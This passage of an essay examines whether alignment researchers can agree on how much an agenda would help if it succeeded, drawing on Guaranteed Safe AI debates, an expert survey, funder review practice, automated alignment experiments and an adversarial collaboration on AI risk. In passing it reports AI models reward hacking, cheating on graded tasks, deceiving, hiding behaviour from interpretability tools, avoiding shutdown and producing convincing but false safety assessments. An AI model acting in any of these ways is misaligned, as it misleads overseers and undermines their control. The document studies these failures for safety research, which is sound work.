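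Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a widely used tool for testing software, disputes both feasibility and usefulness in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He thinks a large neural network has far too many weights for anyone to prove much about it, and that biologists know too little to write a specification for safe DNA. He also argues that even with a proof relative to a world model, someone would still have to show that the model matches reality. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that such software could compete with machine learning at what machine learning does best. If it can't, people will go on building the riskier systems.

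Nora Ammann's reply, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, makes the agenda look more feasible by requiring less of the world model. The model can overstate a danger as long as it never understates it. To show that a virus can't infect people, for example, researchers don't need to simulate a body. They could check each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would be safe. Ammann doesn't claim that the method is feasible today.

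Ammann also narrows the goal. She considers the approach suitable for well-understood domains, such as power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. The approach would contain a dangerous AI system so that people could use its work, without changing what the system is trying to do. ojorgensen's definition of alignment is about building systems that do what we want, so containment arguably doesn't count as alignment. Two people could therefore agree that the approach would make AGI much safer and still answer the conditional question differently.

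In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when the subject is feasibility, but say that near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when the subject is importance. He allowed that these were often different advocates. With invented numbers, here is why the switch matters:

| What success means | s | c | s × c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantees for a few well-understood domains | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
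| Guarantees for AGI used anywhere | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.005 |

Combining s from the top row with c from the bottom row would give 0.30, which is at least fifty times too high. A critic could make the opposite mistake by combining the low s with the low c, which would give 0.0001.

The critics therefore dispute either feasibility or usefulness, depending on the version. Few would deny that guarantees covering AGI everywhere would help. Dickson himself writes that proofs about physical systems would have "tremendous financial and practical value". The critics' main objection is that nobody will get such guarantees. The modest version is more feasible, but there is more disagreement about how much it would contribute to AI safety. One commenter on Ammann's post would welcome better software security but said it wasn't really an AI safety agenda. Another replied that it was inseparable from AI safety,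 because a hostile state that stole a powerful model could ruin any plan for using it carefully.

If this pattern is general, it is a problem for the 2022 proposal, because people will agree most readily about the kinds of success they least expect.

The agenda's main public funder, a British government body called the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has also changed its mind about how success would help. The original plan for its Safeguarded AI programme under David Dalrymple, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that check its outputs before they take effect.

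Dalrymple cancelled a phase of the programme that would have trained specialised AI to use the new mathematical tools. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that ordinary AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million to the tools themselves. By May 2026 Ammann, who now directs the programme, had also concluded in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme aims instead to make society more resilient, for instance by verifying the software that runs critical infrastructure.

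So progress in AI made part of the work easier, but politics weakened the original reason for expecting the work to help. Someone who had accepted the conditional claim in 2024 because of gatekeepers would have had to reconsider it two years later, even if every theorem had turned out as hoped. Judging c may take fewer predictions than judging promise, but in this case it still required a prediction about international politics.

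### A survey that asked about both

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists about the importance and tractability of 105 areas of technical safety research, grouped into 20 categories. The survey came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written work that they cited as examples of the areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people rated at least one area. Each chose the categories they knew about and rated their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

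The statement about importance was that resolving an area's core challenges and "implementing the resulting solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant the loss of more than 100 lives or more than $10 billion in economic impact. This conditional claim is close to the one in the 2022 proposal, but it is easier to accept for two reasons. It assumes that people adopt the solutions, which removes the doubts about adoption that can make c small. It also covers harms much less severe than those a misaligned AGI might cause, so a specialist in data-centre security could strongly agree while thinking only of cyberattacks.

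The tractability statement was that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements" on the area's challenges. This differs from the likelihood of success because an extra $10 million might bring clear progress towards a goal that nobody will ever reach. It might also do very little for an area that will probably succeed but needs $1 billion, or already has plenty of money.

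O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average ratings to get its "promise". This resembles s × c, but ratings on an agreement scale are not probabilities, so the ranking is a rough guide at best. For example, an area that everyone considered tractable but useless would score 5 × 1 = 5 and rank above an area rated 2 on both, which would score 4.

Here are some of the average ratings, with the number of people who gave them in brackets:

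| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) |
| Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) | 4.00 (9) | 3.22 (9) |
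| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) |
| Embedded agency | 3.55 (11) | 3.09 (11) |
| Double descent and overparameterization | 2.00 (3) | 3.33 (3) |

The pattern ojorgensen had in mind appears in the results for ELK, the plan to make an AI system reveal what it knows, and IDA, which trains models to imitate a person working with AI assistants. On average, respondents agreed that solving either would significantly reduce severe harm, but they were much closer to neutral about what $10 million would achieve. Embedded agency, which includes many of the questions in MIRI's old theoretical programme, has a similar but smaller gap. The areas near the bottom of the ranking are mostly theories of how deep learning works, a field whose puzzles include double descent.

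O'Brien and colleagues published averages for 76 areas, after excluding 29 with too few replies. Importance has the higher average in 54 areas and tractability in 15, with seven ties. Average importance reaches 4 ("agree") in 40 areas, while average tractability does so in only 17. So these specialists' doubts were usually about how much the money would achieve. This supports the premise that disputes are mostly about feasibility, though many people were rating their own field and had good reason to think it important and short of money.

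Specialists can disagree even when their average rating is high. Eight ratings average 4.25 if two people say 5 and six say 4, but also if six say 5 and two say 2, in which case a quarter of the specialists would be rejecting the conditional claim. O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the spread of ratings for ELK or IDA, but they did publish variances for the five areas with the most agreement and the ten with the least. The variance is about 1 if half the raters say 2 and half say 4, and about 4 if half say 1 and half say 5.

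| Area | Variance, importance | Variance, tractability | More disagreement about |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Most agreement* | | | |
| Detecting unmeasured or latent capabilities | 0.38 | 0.20 | Importance |
| Multi-agent security | 0.29 | 0.40 | Tractability |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 0.55 | 0.33 | Importance |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 0.44 | 0.46 | Tractability |
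| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 0.50 | 0.44 | Importance |
| *Least agreement* | | | |
| Verifiable and robust AI architectures | 2.63 | 2.97 | Tractability |
| Feature and circuit analysis | 2.95 | 2.17 | Importance |
| Datacenter security | 2.14 | 2.29 | Tractability |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks | 1.30 | 2.70 | Tractability |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 1.95 | 1.95 | Neither |
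| Hardware-integrated monitoring and verification | 1.95 | 1.90 | Importance |
| Interpretability foundations | 2.55 | 1.29 | Importance |
| Causal incentives | 1.43 | 2.32 | Tractability |
| Robustness to underspecification | 1.77 | 1.87 | Tractability |
| Specialized chips to compute encrypted data | 2.29 | 1.33 | Importance |

Respondents disagreed more about importance in seven areas, more about tractability in seven, and equally about both in one. The average variance was 1.54 for importance and 1.51 for tractability. If conditional claims were much easier to agree on, we would expect importance to have the lower variance in most areas.

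For interpretability foundations, the area that covers how neural networks represent concepts, people disagreed far more about whether solving the problems would reduce harm than about whether money would bring progress. For causal incentives, which uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an AI system has reason to do, they disagreed more about whether money would bring progress. Perhaps interpretability researchers all agree that more money produces more results, but disagree about what the results are for.

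Respondents disagreed most about verifiable and robust architectures, the area that includes Guaranteed Safe AI. Because the ratings are whole numbers, much of what the 12 respondents answered can be worked out from the published averages and variances. On importance, seven or eight of them must have answered 5, and three or four must have answered 1 or 2, with nobody neutral. On tractability, there were five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. More respondents supported the conditional claim, that the area is important, than the claim that it is tractable, but about the same number opposed each.

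This is still weak evidence, because between 5 and 16 people rated each of the 15 areas on each question, so one person can change the result. At least one of the eight people who rated the importance of interpretability foundations must have answered 1, and without that answer the variance would have been 1.90 instead of 2.55.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked areas by the average of the two variances, which could also hide the pattern we are looking for. An area with a variance of 0.4 for importance and 3.0 for tractability would strongly support the argument that conditional claims are easier to agree on, but its average of 1.7 would put it just outside the list. The other 61 areas may include several like it.

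Finally, the raters chose their own categories. Someone who thinks agent foundations or interpretability is a waste of time is less likely to have published on it, been invited, or picked that category. ojorgensen wanted agreement between an agenda's supporters and its critics, and a survey of people who work on a subject provides little evidence of whether the two groups agree.

### What science funders have found

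Research funders have much more experience of asking the two questions separately. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) long had reviewers score each application on five criteria: significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. For significance, reviewers considered what would improve in science or medicine if the project achieved its aims, which is a conditional claim. For approach, they considered whether the methods were good enough to achieve those aims, which is closer to s.

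In January 2025 the NIH introduced a simpler framework that makes the division clearer. Reviewers now give one score for the importance of the research, which combines significance and innovation, and another for its rigor and feasibility. They judge the applicants' expertise and resources only as adequate or not. They also give an overall score, which is not calculated from the other two.

Matthew Eblen and colleagues (2016) studied more than 123,700 applications for the NIH's main type of grant, from 2010 to 2013. The score for approach was the best predictor of both the overall score and whether an application was funded, and the score for significance was the second best. This fits the idea that reviewers' doubts are mostly about feasibility, but the study shows why some applications do better than others, not why two reviewers disagree about the same one. If nearly every applicant proposes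 to study an important disease, the scores for significance will be similar and can't explain much of the difference in overall scores. Alignment may differ from medicine in this way. In the 2025 survey, the average rating for importance ranged from 2.00 to 5.00 across areas, while the average for tractability ranged only from 2.33 to 4.33.

Reviewers can agree very little about the quality of whole applications. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 NIH applications and found essentially no agreement. However, all of the applications had eventually won funding, so they may have differed little in quality. Elena Erosheva and colleagues (2021) showed that measures of agreement are often near zero when a study includes only strong applications. Similarly, a panel that considers only the alignment field's favourite agendas might seem more divided than it is. Neither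 study shows whether reviewers agree more about importance than about feasibility.

A method developed by the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI) divides the judgement more finely. Experts assess each possible research question on a list, judging whether researchers could answer it, whether the resulting treatment would work, whether health services could deliver the treatment, how much disease it would prevent, and whether the benefits would reach the people who need them most. All but the first of these criteria belong to c, so the method works rather like a short theory of change. CHNRI exercises usually report the experts' average agreement across all the criteria for each research question. That helps someone choosing between research questions, but it doesn't show whether the experts agreed more about feasibility or about benefit.

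The Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, has promoted a form of review closer to the arithmetic of s and c. Reviewers estimate the probability of each possible outcome of a project and, separately, how valuable it would be. The funder multiplies each probability by the corresponding value and adds the products. The funder can then see when two reviewers hold the same overall opinion for different reasons.

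Funders' experience therefore shows that reviewers can answer the conditional question on its own, but not that they agree on the answer. Reviewers can answer it partly because applicants for medical grants write down their project's aims, so every reviewer assumes the same success. They can also draw on a long record of what happened when earlier treatments worked. Alignment researchers could easily write down their aims too, but they have no such record for AGI, and the record would help most with c.

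## Practical difficulties and the procedures that try to meet them

### Whether results on present systems carry over

Nobody has seen how AGI systems turn out, so researchers have to start from experiments on weaker systems when they estimate c. They disagree about how much these experiments show about AGI, and *Disagreements about Alignment* calls this disagreement "perhaps the biggest barrier" to a sound field. On the spectrum of opinion the post describes, the most optimistic view is that a method that aligns weaker systems will also align AGI, so ordinary experiments will settle most disputes. The most pessimistic view is that success on weaker systems gives no information about AGI.

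To place researchers on this spectrum, we can ask how often a method that would fail on AGI would still pass today's tests. Suppose three researchers each give a method a 20% chance of working on AGI. They agree that a method that works on AGI would pass today's tests 90% of the time. The method then passes:

| | Chance that a method that fails on AGI passes today | Chance that this method works on AGI, now that it has passed |
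|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 0.1 | 0.69 |
| Moderate | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.20 |

The three started with the same opinion and saw the same result, but now disagree by a factor of more than three. So experimental success can make consensus harder to reach, at least for a while.

Some of the best recent evidence for the optimists comes from an experiment in which AI agents did the alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). Each agent read the literature, proposed a way to retrain the model, trained it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the score to decide what to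 try next. According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault.

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the fixes generalised. For all ten faults, the top method improved on the original model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, the best methods reduced almost every fault. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

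In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Within about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found some 2,400 training examples that closed 65% of the gap on Petri, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This time the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the result is weaker evidence of transfer than the earlier audits.

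These results show that a fix can survive a change of test and a moderate increase in size. Chen and colleagues claim little more than that. They studied only faults that public benchmarks or auditing tools can measure, and they treat those measurements as stand-ins for how a model behaves in real use. They did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Some faults may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and others may appear only when an agent works for days. The German trade magazine Digital Magazin made a similar point in *Alignment sofort automatisiert*, writing that doing better on ten defined tests doesn't prove that a system is robust outside them.

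An earlier experiment shows that methods can fail to transfer across a much smaller gap than the one to AGI. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a weak model taught a stronger one, as in weak-to-strong generalization. A method scored 0 if the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 1 if the strong model reached its full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Their best method still scored 0.94 on mathematics but only 0.47 on coding, and their second-best made the coding results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a model already in commercial use, it found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports a gain of 0.5 points.

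Anthropic thinks this may reflect the limits of an early trial, which tested one idea with a simple scoring method. But it also observes that the agents tend to exploit opportunities specific to the models and data they are given. *Takes on automating alignment* suggests that people might have beaten the agents by running as many experiments. If the agents did better because they ran more experiments, they also had more chances to find something that happened to suit one dataset.

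Results also depend on the gap in capability between teacher and student. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) reports larger improvements when the two models are close in size. A 7-billion-parameter model taught another of the same size better than a 1.5-billion-parameter model did. If people are the weak teachers, the gap will grow as AI improves, so experiments with models of similar size may overstate how well the approach would work.

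Researchers can't yet predict how the effects of training will spread, even within present models. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* compares two experiments in which researchers deliberately trained a model badly. In 2025 Owain Evans and colleagues taught a model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, recommending theft and naming Hitler as its favourite historical figure. In August 2026 Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which encouraged cheating. It cheated on graded tasks but otherwise behaved no worse than the normal model, unless a prompt said it would be graded.

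In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) give the most developed argument against trusting such results. They wrote before the August experiment, but their argument applies to it. Letting a very capable system act where it could do serious harm is not a safe way to find out whether it is aligned, so researchers measure something else, such as honesty on a test, and judge what it implies about alignment. This judgement has no clear standard of correctness, and people may get it wrong in the same way every time.

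More experiments help less than one might expect if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a method will work on AGI, and each has an independent 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they all rely on the same assumption, and it has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Bowkis and colleagues fear that researchers will overlook connections like this and become far too confident.

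Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about part of the problem. He thinks much alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and expects more trouble with conceptual work, where people can do little except think. The experiments above are normal science, but deciding what they imply about AGI is at least partly conceptual work, so two people can agree on every result and still disagree about c. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a document first written for Anthropic staff, accepts that most current language models are "pretty well aligned".

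The most promising response is to forecast transfer. Chen and colleagues propose training a model to predict the failures of one generation of AI from information about the generations before it. Researchers could also make similar predictions themselves, recording before each new generation which existing fixes they expect to keep working and checking afterwards. After several rounds, they would know how often a fix that passes on one generation still works on the next. This is like the last column of the table above, with the next generation in place of AGI. The step to AGI might still differ from all the earlier ones, but people would at least know whether the optimists or the pessimists had been predicting better.

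### Questions that people read differently

CaML, a group with its own alignment research agenda, ran short polls in 2026 on disputed questions about AI to map where the field agrees and disagrees. A panel of 15 alignment researchers answered first, followed by readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. CaML defined many of its terms in footnotes, but people still read the statements differently.

One statement was that benchmarks will become useless because models can tell when they are being tested. A footnote defined "useless" to mean that people should no longer treat the results as evidence of how models behave outside tests. One reader still didn't know whether the statement was about 90% or 99.9% of benchmarks, or about present or future ones. He also thought AGI might already exist or might never exist, depending on the definition. He said his answers "could range from strongly disagree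 to strongly agree depending on definitions". He recommended clarifying each question until Metaculus, a forecasting site, could publish it, though he accepted that fewer people would then take part. A CaML organiser agreed that the questions needed the right amount of detail, but also wanted them to stay accessible.

Another statement was itself conditional: if animals continue to exist in a post-AGI world, animal suffering will not persist. Several people disagreed because they took this to mean suffering would fall to zero, which one of them thought would require there to be no animals. The organisers had meant that suffering would fall overwhelmingly, in the way France has "solved" hunger compared with 200 years ago. Some people who expected a large improvement therefore voted against the statement.

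Such a misunderstanding could distort a poll about an alignment agenda. Suppose 80% of researchers think that a lie detector would make catastrophe less likely, and only 10% think that it would solve alignment. If half of each group takes "meaningfully contribute" to mean making catastrophe less likely and half takes it to mean solving alignment, 45% of researchers will say that it would meaningfully contribute. The field will look almost evenly split, even though a large majority would give the same answer to each question asked separately.

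A third statement, that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools, closely resembles a link in an agenda's theory of change. CaML defined "deceptive" and gave examples of how a system might hide its behaviour, but did not say how capable the systems would be. One respondent doubted that current systems could control much of their internal activity but expected future ones to control increasingly large parts of it, and could not record both opinions in a single answer.

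The comments exposed these problems more than the footnotes did. One respondent changed an answer considerably after reading a comment and realising they had misread the question. They hoped that people's written reasons would show how they had interpreted it. Asking for a reason with every rating is therefore an easy improvement. Organisers could also test a conditional claim in advance by describing a few borderline results and asking whether each would count as success. If people disagree, asking for their values of c is of little use.

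### Outsiders, insiders and their criticism

Even when the claim is clearly worded, it is hard to find people who can judge it. Those who understand an agenda best often work on it and want it to look useful, while outsiders may reject a version of it that nobody holds. *Disagreements about Alignment* fairly asks how many people fully understand Christiano's research agenda, one of the best-known in the field.

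The post's main suggestion is red-teaming, in which a group examines an agenda's theory of change and makes the best case it can that the plan will fail. Since most theories of change are public, the group can do most of this without help from the agenda's leading researchers, who would become involved only if the group found a flaw that seemed to deserve more discussion.

ojorgensen's example is Stuart Armstrong's work on ambitious value learning. The difficulty is that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what people value, because the same behaviour can reflect different combinations of values and mistakes. For example, someone who eats a whole cake may want cake, or may want to lose weight and have poor self-control. Armstrong's criticism took the form of technical research, so other people could check the reasoning without having to share his opinion of the agenda.

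Most agendas don't rest on an assumption precise enough to be treated this way, and critics have often misunderstood them. Some critics attributed an argument to MIRI that no researcher there seems to have made, and Soares warned that he had probably misunderstood many of the plans he criticised. A red team should therefore first describe the plan and ask the people working on it whether the description is right.

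Red teams also have an incentive to find something wrong. Suppose 20 out of 100 agendas have a fatal flaw, and a red team finds 80% of these flaws but also reports a fatal flaw in 30% of the sound agendas. It will report flaws in 40 agendas and be mistaken about 24 of them, or 60%. The reports are still useful, because the leading researchers have 40 agendas to look at instead of 100. But funders would make a serious mistake if they dropped all 40, because they would lose 24 sound agendas.

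Distillation, or rewriting research so that more people can understand it, would make red-teaming easier. ojorgensen would like distillers to explain the assumptions behind an agenda as well as its results. For instance, Nanda's list of reasons why interpretability matters includes auditing a model for deception. A fuller version would explain why such an audit should be possible for an AGI that is trying to hide its deception. But a good writer may supply a missing step without noticing, leaving readers with a better argument than the researchers have. Distillers can guard against this by marking the steps they supplied, as the shallow reviews do for some theories of change.

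Public dialogue lets researchers correct misunderstandings immediately. The MIRI conversations of 2021 are the prominent example, and ojorgensen took the effort researchers put into them as a sign that they found them valuable. The conversations seem to have been better at finding disagreements than resolving them, since Bensinger could still compile a long list of disputed questions towards the end. ojorgensen also complained that newcomers had to search through forum comments for the best arguments, and might turn instead to machine-learning journals, which discuss foundations much less. ojorgensen had not read the conversations in full either, despite writing about the same disagreements.

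The post suggests that a newsletter or journal could summarise such arguments, although ojorgensen didn't particularly like any of the ideas and worried that one dominant publication might spread the views of one person or group. It also mentions the Polymath projects, in which mathematicians solved some difficult problems by working together. Their success gives some reason to expect that alignment researchers could cooperate, but less reason to expect consensus, because mathematicians can check a finished proof and alignment researchers have nothing comparable to check a value of c against.

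### When discussion moves nobody

People may understand each other well and still not change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024) describes one of the most careful attempts to test this. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to discover why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. It concerned the risk from AI rather than research agendas, so it bears only indirectly on the 2022 proposal.

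The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned participants were all experts in the field, while the sceptics were two experts and nine superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

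| Median chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. Many participants did not attribute even these changes to the arguments they had heard. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so a failure to listen probably doesn't explain why the arguments had so little effect.

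Participants also looked for cruxes that people could settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Forecasting Research Institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the disagreement by only about 5%, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points separating the median pair. It pointed out that people who disagree this much are unlikely to find a single question that would bring them together, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. Even with good definitions, one reader of the institute's post found the capabilities question confusing because one of its criteria seemed much harder to meet than the rest.

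The two groups mostly wanted to know different things. The concerned group's strongest cruxes were about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technology and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that answered one group's questions would often not change the other group's views.

They also differed over what counts as a good reason. The concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help predict the future. One commenter defended the sceptics, arguing that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Another thought the concerned group had to rely on such arguments because it was predicting a break with precedent. An alignment agenda's theory of change is also a theoretical argument with several steps. Someone who distrusts all such arguments may reject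 it without disputing any particular step, and discussing the steps further probably won't help.

One result is more encouraging for the 2022 proposal. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked participants how likely AI was to lead to a wider range of bad outcomes, including a large fall in human well-being, over the next thousand years. The median sceptic said 30%, and the median concerned participant said 40%. The two groups nearly agreed on this question despite differing enormously on another, which is roughly what ojorgensen hoped would happen with conditional claims.

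The numbers also show why c may be the wrong thing to ask these two groups to agree on. A safety method can't remove more risk than there is. Suppose all of the risk came from misaligned AGI, and both groups agreed that a certain method would remove half of it. The concerned group's c would be 0.10 and the sceptics' would be 0.0006, so they would seem to disagree about the method when they disagreed only about the size of the danger. It would be better to ask separately how large the risk is and what share of it the method would remove, though that share may depend on what kind of danger people have in mind.

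In a Delphi panel, a method from the early Cold War, experts privately answer a questionnaire and give their reasons. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and the experts can then revise their answers. This may be repeated over several rounds. In experiments, such panels have usually been more accurate than the average of the same people's first answers, but mostly on questions whose answers could be looked up. Answers normally move closer together from round to round, which can happen because people have learned something or because they don't want to be the odd one out.

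Bowkis and colleagues mention Delphi as one way of improving human judgement of alignment research, but they think such methods are probably insufficient, because there are limits to what people can judge however carefully they deliberate. This warning is sensible, since more rounds won't reveal a mistaken assumption about AGI that all the panellists share. Delphi is more useful against undue influence, because panellists don't know which answers came from famous researchers. The adversarial collaboration gives some reason to worry about such influence, because a highly informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk.

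### The costs of seeking consensus

Even if these procedures work, they may not be worth using. The plainest cost is time. ojorgensen concedes that if the main agendas are already sound, examining their foundations simply slows down alignment research. *Disagreements about Alignment* gives three replies:

- If an agenda turns out to rest on a false premise, its researchers can move to a better one.
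- The field may not need its best researchers for this work.
- Clearer foundations might help the people working within an agenda, though ojorgensen was not certain of this.

The second reply is difficult to act on because outsiders who understand an agenda are hard to find. Less experienced people can write summaries and look for gaps, but someone who knows the work well has to check what they produce.

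Each of the 22 participants in the adversarial collaboration spent between 25 and 100 hours on it, for a total of 550 to 2,200 hours, not counting the organisers' time. The upper figure is a little over one person's working year. Doing the same for fifty agendas could take 110,000 hours, or about sixty people working for a year. That would be too much for a field of this size, but the field could manage a few such exercises if it chose agendas whose funding depended on the answer.

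A field can also lose good ideas if people defer to an unreasonable critic. The post says only that some risk of this is unavoidable and that people should keep it in mind. To reduce the risk, panellists could give their first estimates privately, and the panel could record the reason for any negative verdict so that others could reopen the question if the reason stopped applying. For example, Segerie became more hopeful about the feasibility of interpretability after the development of sparse autoencoders, so researchers who had dropped the subject because of his original objections might have had reason to regret it.

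The post also considers whether consensus might be easier to reach later. Someone might doubt that interpretability combined with adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail) will align an AGI, but be convinced by the results when researchers try the combination on an AGI before deployment. In that case, it would have been better for everyone to continue with their own agendas and argue at the end. ojorgensen replies that some early consensus would still help, because the field could agree in advance on what a solution might look like.

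A stronger reply, from later work, is that agreement at the end may be easy for the wrong reasons. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment research could produce a convincing assessment that a system is safe when it is not, especially if AI agents do the research and developers have trained them to win human approval. By then there would probably also be pressure to deploy the system. People who have already written down which results should convince them, and why, will find it harder to lower their standards. But early agreement shouldn't bind anyone too tightly, since researchers will know more about the method once it exists.

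Finally, many people in the field may think that firm foundations are too difficult to establish. ojorgensen accepts that a perfectly sound agenda could be too difficult to produce, but thinks that people can at least analyse the foundations of the agendas they have. This seems right on the evidence so far, because researchers have repeatedly located disagreements, although they have resolved them much less often.

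### An illustration with one claim

The following invented example shows how several of these procedures might fit together. Twelve researchers want to know whether they agree that a lie detector for AI models would meaningfully contribute to aligning AGI. Four work on such detectors, four have criticised them, and four come from neighbouring fields.

1. They write the success condition. By the end of 2029, a detector catches 99% of the planted lies told by the most capable models then available. It raises at most one false alarm per 1,000 true statements and adds at most 10% to the cost of running the model.
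2. They test the wording on borderline results. One is a detector that meets these figures only for yes-or-no questions. Half of the group would count it and half wouldn't, so they add that the detector must work on ordinary conversation.
3. They decide what "meaningfully" means. Success must remove at least 10% of the risk that AGI turns out misaligned. They suppose that somebody brings the success about while alignment stays exactly as hard as it is.
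4. They write the theory of change as three links: the detector still works on AGI, developers use it, and heeding its warnings prevents a bad outcome.
5. Everyone privately estimates the risk and the probability of each link, given the earlier ones, and writes a short reason.
6. The supporters and critics summarise each other's reasons until both sides accept the summaries. Everyone then revises anonymously.

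After the revision, the whole group gives the second link a probability of 0.6 and the third 0.5. Supporters give the first link 0.75, critics give it 0.16, and the other four are in between. Multiplying the three probabilities, supporters expect the detector to remove 22.5% of the risk, while critics expect 4.8%, and only the supporters accept the claim.

Comparing values of c would have hidden this disagreement. The supporters think the risk is 0.2, so their c is 0.045. The critics are more worried about AGI and think the risk is 0.6, so their c is 0.029. The two values of c look fairly close, although the two sides disagree by a factor of almost five about what fraction of the danger the detector would remove.

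The group now looks for a test that would change people's minds about the first link. The code page for the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab* gives an example of a test that wouldn't. If someone puts the risk from AI at 3%, and would still put it at 3% after a deadly cyberattack, they learn nothing about that risk from whether the attack happens. So the researchers ask what each side would believe after each possible result.

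One test of today's best detector is to run it on the next generation of models without retraining it. A second is to run it on a model that a different team has trained to evade it.

| Result | Probability, according to supporters | Share of risk removed, according to supporters | Probability, according to critics | Share of risk removed, according to critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the next generation | 0.7 | 27% | 0.3 | 9% |
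| Fails on the next generation | 0.3 | 12% | 0.7 | 3% |
| Works on the evasive model | 0.5 | 27% | 0.1 | 21% |
| Fails on the evasive model | 0.5 | 18% | 0.9 | 3% |

Supporters would learn more from the first test, but neither result would bring the two sides to the same verdict. Even if the detector worked on the next generation, the critics would stay just below the 10% line, because they mainly worry about systems that hide their lies. The second test could produce agreement. If the detector worked on the evasive model, both sides would put its contribution well above 10%. If it failed, the supporters would still accept the claim and the critics would still reject it.

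The group records that it has not reached consensus, and that its members agree about the second and third links but disagree about whether the detector would work on AGI. It also records each side's predictions for both tests and arranges to meet again after someone runs the second.
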